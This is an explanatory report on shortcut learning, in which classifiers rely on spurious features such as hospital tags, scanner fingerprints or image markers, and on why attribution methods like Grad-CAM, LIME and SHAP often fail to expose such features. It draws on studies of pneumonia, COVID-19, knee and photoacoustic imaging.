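# Shortcut learning in datasets, and why explanation methods often miss simple spurious correlations

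## What a shortcut is, why test scores hide it, and how explanation methods work

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching his questioners, who unknowingly changed their posture and expression when the taps reached the right number. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

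A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It may score well by relying on a feature that has little to do with the task, and then fail where that feature is missing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. The word is also used for the feature behind such a rule, and this report mostly uses it that way. In this sense, a *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to work.

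The term "shortcut" overlaps with "spurious correlation" and "dataset artifact". A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and the label that comes from how the data arose and is not part of the intended task. A *dataset artifact* is a trace left by collecting, recording or labelling the data, such as a tag, a scanner's signature or an annotator's habit. Some spurious correlations come from artifacts, and others reflect real patterns in the world. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates both kinds with a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so the background would predict the label even in a perfect sample. A photographer's signature that happens to be only on the waterbird pictures predicts the label only in that collection.

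A *confounder* is a common cause of a feature and the label, so the feature predicts the label even though it isn't part of the task. If one hospital stamps a mark on its images and also admits sicker patients, the hospital is a confounder, and the mark predicts illness. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" more loosely, for the shortcut feature itself, but the survey recommends keeping the causal meaning. It also points out that removing confounders would not remove every shortcut. For example, a bandage in a picture can be an effect of the injury, so it predicts the injury without a common cause.

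### Who decides that a correlation is spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or through a third variable rather than from a causal link. Machine-learning researchers rarely use this definition. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious was that it does not generalise to new data (44% of papers). Other reasons were that the feature is irrelevant to the task (36%), that relying on it does harm (28%), and that a human would not use it (18%). Many papers gave more than one reason.

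A correlation can be spurious on one of these grounds but not on another. Bell and Wang give the example of the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, since the moon's phase drives both, but it is stable, and a model that predicts tides from moonlight might do quite well. The judgement also depends on the purpose. If the aim were to sort birds by habitat, the water in the background would be the relevant feature and the shape of the bill a distraction. Even judging that a correlation "does not generalise" requires someone to choose which datasets matter, because no correlation holds in every conceivable one.

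All four grounds agree that a metal tag on an X-ray is a shortcut. But it still takes a person who knows what the model is for to call it one, because the images and labels alone don't show which predictive features are intended and which are accidental.

### A tag that scores 90%

Suppose a hospital provides images of 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, and a small tag appears on 90% of the sick patients' images and 10% of the healthy patients'. The developers train a model on a random 80% of the images and keep the rest as a test set. The table shows the results of applying the rule "tag means sick" to these images and to images from a second hospital that tags nobody. The test set counts are expected values, and a real random split would vary a little.

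| Images | Sick with tag | Sick without tag | Healthy with tag | Healthy without tag | Rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 360 | 40 | 40 | 360 | 90% |
| Held-out test set | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Second hospital | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 50% |

At the second hospital, the rule calls everyone healthy. It misses every sick patient and gets half the answers right only because half the patients are healthy. At a clinic without tags where 5% of patients are sick, the same rule is 95% accurate. Because even a useless rule can have high accuracy, many medical studies report AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Counting ties as half, the tag rule has an AUROC of 0.90 at the first hospital and 0.50 at any hospital without tags.

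The held-out test doesn't reveal the shortcut because images are split at random between training and testing, so the tag accompanies sickness equally often in both sets. A test on held-out examples collected in the same way as the training data is called an *in-distribution test*. It catches overfitting, where a model has memorised accidental details of particular training images that don't recur in the test images, but it misses the shortcut because the tag does recur. Collecting ten times as many images from the same hospital would only make the 90% figure more precise.

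Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with a toy problem, in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. Testing on new pictures with the same layout cannot show which one it uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position. The rearranged pictures are an *out-of-distribution test*, a test on data collected differently, where the shortcut may be absent or reversed.

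The held-out images from the first hospital can reveal the shortcut. The rule is wrong on all 20 test images that break the pattern, the 10 untagged sick patients and the 10 tagged healthy ones. A developer who had given every image a *group label*, which records whether the tag is present, could score those 20 separately and see 0% accuracy. A developer who didn't suspect the tag would not have added these labels, and the 20 failures would look like ordinary errors. Another way to check for the shortcut is a partial-input test, such as training a classifier on only the corners of the images to see whether it can predict the diagnosis.

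Choosing the model with the higher test score can mean choosing the one that generalizes worse. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts. One of its cues was the word "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A second version, trained after people had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on the held-out posts. But on separately gathered web pages about the two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version scored 69.0%.

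### Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on the training examples, and sometimes using the shortcut is the best way to do that. Suppose the visible signs of disease at the first hospital give the right answer for 85% of patients, and that within each class the errors of the signs and the tag are independent. Then only the tag is right on 13.5% of images, and only the signs are right on 8.5%. The most accurate rule for these data therefore follows the tag whenever the two disagree.

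Networks also take shortcuts that predict *less* well than the intended feature. One explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to settle on simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. The paper then combines two features in each image by stacking a handwritten zero or one on a photograph of a car or truck. Zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks, so either half is enough to determine the label.

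Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on these pictures. The researchers then randomised one half of the pictures at a time, which breaks that half's link to the label. Randomising the photographs made essentially no difference to the networks' outputs, but randomising the digits left them unable to tell the classes apart. The networks had used only the digits, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%.

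A further experiment used artificial data with one simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy and many complex features that each allowed 100%. Networks reached 100% when trained without the simple feature, but with it they reached about 95% and ignored the complex features. The shortcut therefore lowered their accuracy even on an in-distribution test. Neither averaging several networks nor training them on deliberately perturbed inputs removed the bias. These are extreme, purpose-built datasets, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect holds more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias more generally and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

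Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that "simple" tends to run together. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label. *Availability* is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. Their main experiment varies the two independently. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, $z_c$ for the core feature and $z_s$ for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time; the sign of the shortcut number matches it at most that often. The input is a list of 100 values,

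$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without making it any more informative.

The researchers trained networks on 3,200 such examples and mapped their decisions over a grid of 900 points. They compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, because that classifier may also make some use of the shortcut. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was the poorer predictor. For example, one setting that produced a bias used a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear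 models had almost no bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. A mathematical analysis of simplified two-layer networks is consistent with both results.

The effect also appears in images. When the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, a standard image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the less reliable predictor. This may be part of why backgrounds so often become shortcuts. A tag on an X-ray is small, which should make it less available, but it is bright, it looks the same every time, and a model can detect it without learning any anatomy. It is plausibly far more available than a faint shadow on a lung. Availability does not explain every shortcut, though. The 2024 survey cites work in which models used a spurious feature that was no easier to learn than the intended one.

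### How explanation methods work

If the test score can't reveal that the model relies on the tag, one might look at how the model handled a particular image. An *explanation method* is any procedure meant to show what a model's prediction depended on, and it is *post hoc* if people apply it after training. Most of the common ones are *feature attributions*, which score each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, for its part in the prediction. The scores drawn over an image form an *attribution map*, also called a saliency map or heatmap.

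The oldest of the maps in common use is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced it for deep image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), starting from a linear model, in which the score of class $c$ is $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

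$$w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x_0}.$$

One backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives. At each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. This value measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly.

Gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person, so a local average should mean more than the value at one point. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes a gradient map $M_c$ for each noisy copy, and averages them:

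$$\text{SG}_c(x) = \frac{M_c(x + \epsilon_1) + \dots + M_c(x + \epsilon_n)}{n}.$$

Each $\epsilon_i$ is a separate draw of Gaussian noise. A noise level of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well in their trials, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference.

Integrated Gradients deals with a different weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1. Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

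$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, this gives $x$ the full credit of 1. The attributions always sum to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. The integral is multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for a black pixel when the baseline is black. Such a pixel receives no attribution, so a black tag would be invisible on the map however much the network depended on it. Smilkov and colleagues note the same problem in maps that multiply gradients by pixel values, where a black ball on a white background is never highlighted.

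Grad-CAM works inside the network instead of at the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern and keeps track of where it occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight for the whole map, then add the maps up with those weights and discard negative values:

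$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The result is a coarse 14 by 14 grid in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide. They list discovering dataset bias among the method's uses.

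LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the newsgroup experiment, needs no access to the network's insides. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels ("superpixels"), or a text into words, and makes many altered copies with some of the pieces greyed out or deleted. It runs the model $f$ on every copy and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. Formally it picks

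$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between $g$ and $f$ close to $x$, $\pi_x$ defines "close", and $\Omega$ penalises explanations with too many pieces. The weights of $g$ are the explanation. LIME can only give credit to pieces, and Ribeiro and colleagues are frank about what this rules out. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch being present or absent will explain it. A scanner that gives all its images a slightly different contrast would pose the same difficulty.

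SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a game theory rule for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. When features are revealed to the model one at a time, each can change the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when it is revealed, taken over every possible order. With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders, far too many for an image, so in practice software estimates the values.

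SHAP's explanations depend on what it means for a feature to be absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two common definitions, which agree only when the features are independent. The first fills in the missing features with values from other examples, and the second averages the prediction over examples that share the features already revealed. Suppose a model outputs 1 if there is a tag and 0 if not, ignoring the patient's body, and suppose for simplicity that the body reveals sickness perfectly. For a sick patient with a tag, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The first definition gives the tag all 0.5 and the body nothing. Under the second, learning that the body is sick already raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because sick patients usually have tags. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be revealed, the tag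 gets 0.3 and the body 0.2. A reader of the second explanation would wrongly conclude that the model makes substantial use of anatomy.

Three other families of methods return something other than scores on input features. One is concept activation, best known through TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user collects images that contain a concept, such as tags, and random images that do not, then fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the network's internal activations at some layer. The direction that separates them, $v$, represents the concept. TCAV then computes how the class score changes as the activations move slightly along $v$, and reports the fraction of the class's images for which the score rises. Because the user must choose the concept beforehand, the method can only test for shortcuts the user already suspects.

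Influence functions rank training examples. For a given prediction, they estimate how its loss, the measure of error that training minimises, would change if one training example $z$ counted slightly more and the developers trained the model again. The estimate avoids the retraining:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, x) = -\nabla L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The user sees the most influential training images. If the model relies on the tag, many of them may have tags, but they will also have ribs, lungs and everything else an X-ray has in it, and the user has to spot what they share.

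A counterfactual image is a version of the input altered as little as possible to change the prediction. A second network usually generates it, because arbitrary pixel changes can flip a prediction without forming anything recognizable. Comparing the two images shows what changed. If the only change is a tag added in the corner, and the prediction goes from "healthy" to "sick", the tag affects the prediction. But a generator trained on the same hospital's images may add the tag and the signs of disease together, because they nearly always occur together in those images.

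Other methods include Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the prediction score back through the network layer by layer to the pixels. The methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of the disagreement arises because the methods define credit differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the value that limits the output, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

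### The audit argument

The case for using these methods to find shortcuts is intuitive, and Ribeiro and colleagues put it clearly. They take up an example in which a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. Someone looking at the raw data and the predictions would have great trouble noticing that. Someone looking at an explanation would find the ID number on the list of reasons. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

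1. The model relies on the shortcut.
2. The explanation shows what the model relies on.
3. A person who looks at the explanation recognises what it shows as a shortcut.

If all three hold, inspecting explanations will expose the shortcut before anyone uses the model. The ID number example makes each look safe, because the feature has a name, has its own column, and is plainly not a symptom.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people notice a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to label animals by the snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, with a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. Before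 seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students said they trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

That is a large shift, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters had made sure that the classifier relied on snow. Snow fills whole patches of a photograph, so LIME can display it, and people already know that snow is not part of a wolf. The same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, and none of them judged a sound model, so the result doesn't show whether explanations would also have lowered their trust in a good classifier. In another of the paper's experiments, simulated users chose between two classifiers with the help of explanations, but the simulation told them which features to distrust, which assumes the third premise.

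Auditors also use the argument in reverse, concluding that a model has no shortcut because its explanations look sensible. This requires more of the method, which must reveal, in the images the auditor happens to open, *everything* important that the model relies on. A suspicious patch on a map doesn't prove that there is a shortcut either, because it may be a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label but helps the model remove noise from another feature.

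The second premise is hard to check on an ordinary model because nobody knows what the model relies on. Lacking this ground truth, Smilkov and colleagues judged maps partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. A map that correctly showed a model relying on the snow behind a wolf would do badly by that standard. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test that separated a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead. Experimenters can get around this problem with a *planted shortcut*. They add a tag or a watermark to real data, train a model on it, and confirm that its predictions change when they remove the mark, so they know what a correct explanation has to show.

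## X-ray classifiers that learned the hospital instead of the disease

Real X-rays can contain shortcuts much like the hospital tag, even though no experimenter planted them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. They believed they were the first to do this for a network that reads X-rays.

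### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were labeled positive, than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept each patient's images together, so that nobody appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives each neural network's AUROC on held-out images.

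| Trained on | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on its own in-distribution test, much higher than the other networks scored on theirs. But on either hospital's images alone, it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's images. The pooled test set contains only these same images, so the higher score must come from comparing patients at different hospitals.

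In nearly three-quarters of the pairs that AUROC compares in the pooled set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A network can rank all of these pairs correctly by scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and got an AUROC of 0.861.

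The pooled network scored 0.931 internally and 0.815 in Indiana. Zech and colleagues treat this gap as a failure to generalise, and the internal score would certainly have misled anyone who expected the same result in Indiana. But the Indiana patients all come from one source, so it is fairer to compare 0.815 with the network's scores within a single hospital, 0.733 and 0.805, and it is no worse than those. It was also the highest of the three networks' scores in Indiana. In this comparison, the shortcut inflated the internal score without visibly harming the external one.

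The researchers tested whether a network would rely more on the hospital as the hospital became more predictive of pneumonia. They built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every cohort, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. The second column below shows the AUROC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated from the disease rates.

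| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, pooled test set | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When they differed, its score rose by as much as 0.16 on its own test set and fell by as much as 0.09 in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the Indiana score was 0.645 to 0.819 when the rates were equal and 0.552 to 0.730 when they differed most.

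### A signature spread over the whole image

A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can tell from the image which hospital the X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images.

The researchers then divided each X-ray into the 49 regions used by the network's last convolutional layer and calculated how strongly each region, taken alone, indicated that the image came from NIH. Across 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. Because so much of each image indicated NIH, the researchers subtracted the average from each map to bring out the strongest features. A metal token in the corner then stood out, which technicians place there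 to mark the patient's left or right side.

Cropping out the token would not hide the hospital, because the hospital can also be identified from most of the other regions. Someone who had only the adjusted map might still try it. Zech and colleagues suggest that the remaining cues are subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images. The maps describe the network that identified hospitals, so they show which cues were available to the pneumonia network but not which ones it used. The evidence that it used the hospital comes from the scores.

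A model trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut. The researchers discovered how the network might be telling the departments apart only when they went through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours and distinctive text.

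### COVID-19 images from separate sources

Mount Sinai and NIH each had patients with and without pneumonia, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed this design and examined the resulting classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021 (Allen School, 2021).

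The first of their two datasets was built in the usual way. Its negatives were the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used, and its positives were 408 images from 262 patients that another project had gathered from websites and the figures of scientific papers. The second dataset was meant to be a cleaner comparison, with both classes from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several hospitals in the same regional system, though the positives and negatives dated from different periods.

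The classifiers trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset. When tested on the other dataset, their AUROC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Guessing would score 0.5, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and about 60% in the second, which shows that drawing both classes from one region had not solved the problem.

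DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause using Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many real images as baselines instead of using a single black one, so black pixels don't automatically get a score of zero. Some of the attribution maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the published figures, or the edges of the image. One COVID-19 image had its strongest highlights in the bottom corners, and another had highlights only on the diaphragm.

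The researchers also trained two image-generating networks, one to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and the other to do the reverse. The networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as the disease does, but they also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. They were trained without reference to the classifiers, so their changes show how the two groups of images differ, not necessarily what the classifiers used. The classifiers did assign the altered images to the new class, so they relied on at least some of the changes. But because the lungs and the markers changed together, this doesn't show which of them mattered.

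Manual edits to the X-rays showed that markers and shoulder position affected the classifier's predictions. Exchanging only the markers between one positive and one negative image raised the negative image's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63. Exchanging random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tend to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

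The external test showed how inflated the internal scores were, but not why. The researchers used the maps to choose what to edit, and the edits established that the markers and the shoulders affected the predictions. But the maps were much easier to interpret because the researchers knew that the two classes came from different sources and had already seen the classifiers fail elsewhere. Someone with only the maps would have had to decide whether a highlighted diaphragm was suspicious. Averaging all the images in each collection also revealed the differences in markers and borders, and doesn't require a classifier.

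Some differences between COVID-19 collections would be hard to see on any explanation map because they affect the whole image, like the sepia tone that LIME cannot explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that networks could separate the classes in COVIDx, an early open collection, by the sharpness and contrast of the images. Three other collections, curated by medical professionals, did not have this shortcut.

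*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a review a year into the pandemic found few models fit for clinical use. Better network designs would probably not have helped much, since Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the choice of architecture had made little difference, while changing the data had made a large one. DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every participating hospital contribute both positive and negative images.

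### Beer, refried beans and knees

X-ray datasets for pneumonia or COVID-19 contain real signs of disease, so it takes work to find out how much of a classifier's score comes from them. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) avoided this problem by choosing labels that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They trained networks on images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of knee arthritis, to predict whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans.

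The networks succeeded to a degree. Hill and colleagues write of "surprisingly accurate predictions that lack all face validity", and *AI thought X-rays your knees show if you drink beer*, an announcement from Dartmouth Health, which led the study, calls the results highly accurate. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a commentary on the language people use about AI, calls the accuracy for refried beans moderate, which is a better description. Even moderate accuracy is informative, because no plausible medical finding could explain it.

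An absurd label is a good test because nobody will believe that eating beans leaves a mark on the knee. The score must come from something else that is linked to both the images and diet, and a network that predicts a sensible label may be able to use the same link. If a network predicted future knee pain equally well, researchers might announce that it had found early damage too faint for a radiologist to see, and the score alone could not rule this out. The test is also easy to run, since it needs only another column from the patients' questionnaires and no second hospital.

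It is harder to say what the networks used. Age, sex and body weight affect both knees and eating habits, so the networks could have relied partly on real anatomy. The images also contain traces of when and how they were taken. For instance, if a clinic replaced its scanner and later recruited patients with different diets, the look of the images would predict diet. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year of an X-ray, and that the problem went beyond clues to race or gender. According to ZME Science, extensive preprocessing and normalisation of the images did not remove the patterns.

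The prediction of bean-eating came with saliency maps, which the commentary calls spurious. An attribution method will produce a map for any network it can process, even if the task makes no sense, so a tidy map is not evidence that the network has learned anything medical. Testing whether a network can predict diet has limits too. Success shows that the images contain information indirectly linked to diet, but a network trained to detect arthritis might never use that information. And a network that fails to predict diet may still find a shortcut to some other label.

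### Fingerprints of individual machines

The hospitals in the X-ray studies differed in their scanners, patients and image processing all at once. More recent work on photoacoustic imaging has isolated the effect of the machine. Photoacoustic devices send laser pulses into the body, where tissue absorbs the light and gives off sound. Ultrasound sensors turn the sound into an image of the blood and its oxygen content. Doctors are testing the technique on peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs.

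Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four machines of the same make and model. Tests in water, without patients, showed that three of them differed in sensor noise, laser energy at each wavelength and the signal from the probe's membrane. In patients' images, broken sensors in one machine left rings and streaks, and sensors that responded slightly too early in another left streaks.

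The researchers corrected these faults as well as they could. A measure of how strongly the images depended on the machine (0 means no dependence) fell from 0.440 to 0.189, while the same measure for disease barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.043. So even the corrected images carried more information about the machine than about disease, at least in the image summary the measure used. A network could still tell the two machines apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. It could do this from the tissue alone, without the area above the skin where the streaks were most obvious. Given patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it scored 0.98 using several wavelengths and 0.74 using one.

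Bender and colleagues then trained disease classifiers on sets of patients in which machine and disease were correlated to different degrees. In equal groups, a correlation of strength 0.5 would mean that three-quarters of the sick patients and one-quarter of the healthy ones were X-rayed on the same machine. The classifier trained at that strength did well only on test sets with a similar or stronger correlation in the same direction. It tended to label patients from one machine sick and patients from the other healthy. With a perfect correlation, the classifiers' answers depended entirely on the machine. A classifier trained on uncorrelated data did about equally well on every test set.

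Maps from a variant of Grad-CAM followed the same pattern. Without a correlation, they mostly highlighted the central tissue, where one would expect signs of disease. As the correlation grew, the highlights moved to the edges and the area above the skin, and with a perfect correlation they settled on an arc where one machine's noise appears. The method succeeded here, but the researchers already knew where that noise was. A map centred on the tissue would not show that a classifier was not relying on the machine, since a network can recognise the machine from tissue alone. *Mask of Truth*, a study that covers parts of medical images to find out what networks depend on, describes the same difficulty with photographs of the eye, where a network may use the wrong feature within the correct region.

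A patient's own traits, such as sex, can also serve as a shortcut. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, found that networks could predict a person's sex from photoacoustic images of the calf with an AUROC of 0.75. When all the sick patients in the training set were men, the AUROC of a classifier for artery disease fell by 0.21 on a test set with equal disease rates in men and women. The performance of the classifier trained on balanced data again held steady. The study had only 147 participants, and the interval around the 0.75 runs from 0.52 to 0.94, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

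### Other reasons for a lower score elsewhere

A model's performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcut learning. The new patients may be harder to diagnose, or the hospital may label disease differently. Its scanners may show real signs of disease in a form absent from the training data. If the test included few patients, the drop may be due to chance.

Zech and colleagues trained some networks on images from a single hospital, so those networks couldn't use the hospital to predict the label during training. Yet the NIH network's score fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. It might have learned a shortcut from differences between departments or scanners within NIH, but the drop could also have other causes. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The labelling software there also counted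 an image as positive if the radiologist had explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites.

Differences between patients might explain part of the 0.931 on the pooled test set. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.862 on that set, although it could not have learned from them that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia. It must have generally rated pneumonia as more likely in Mount Sinai images, perhaps because those patients looked sicker. The engineered cohorts help rule out patient differences as the full explanation. In two of them, pneumonia was more common at NIH, the reverse of the natural pattern, and the internal scores still rose, to 0.807 and 0.849. If the networks had only been responding to sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai, those scores should have fallen.

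Differences in labeling could have explained the gap in the COVID-19 study. Images from scientific papers probably show the disease clearly, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, counting a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. It also remained with simpler networks, so the size of the original network is an unlikely cause.

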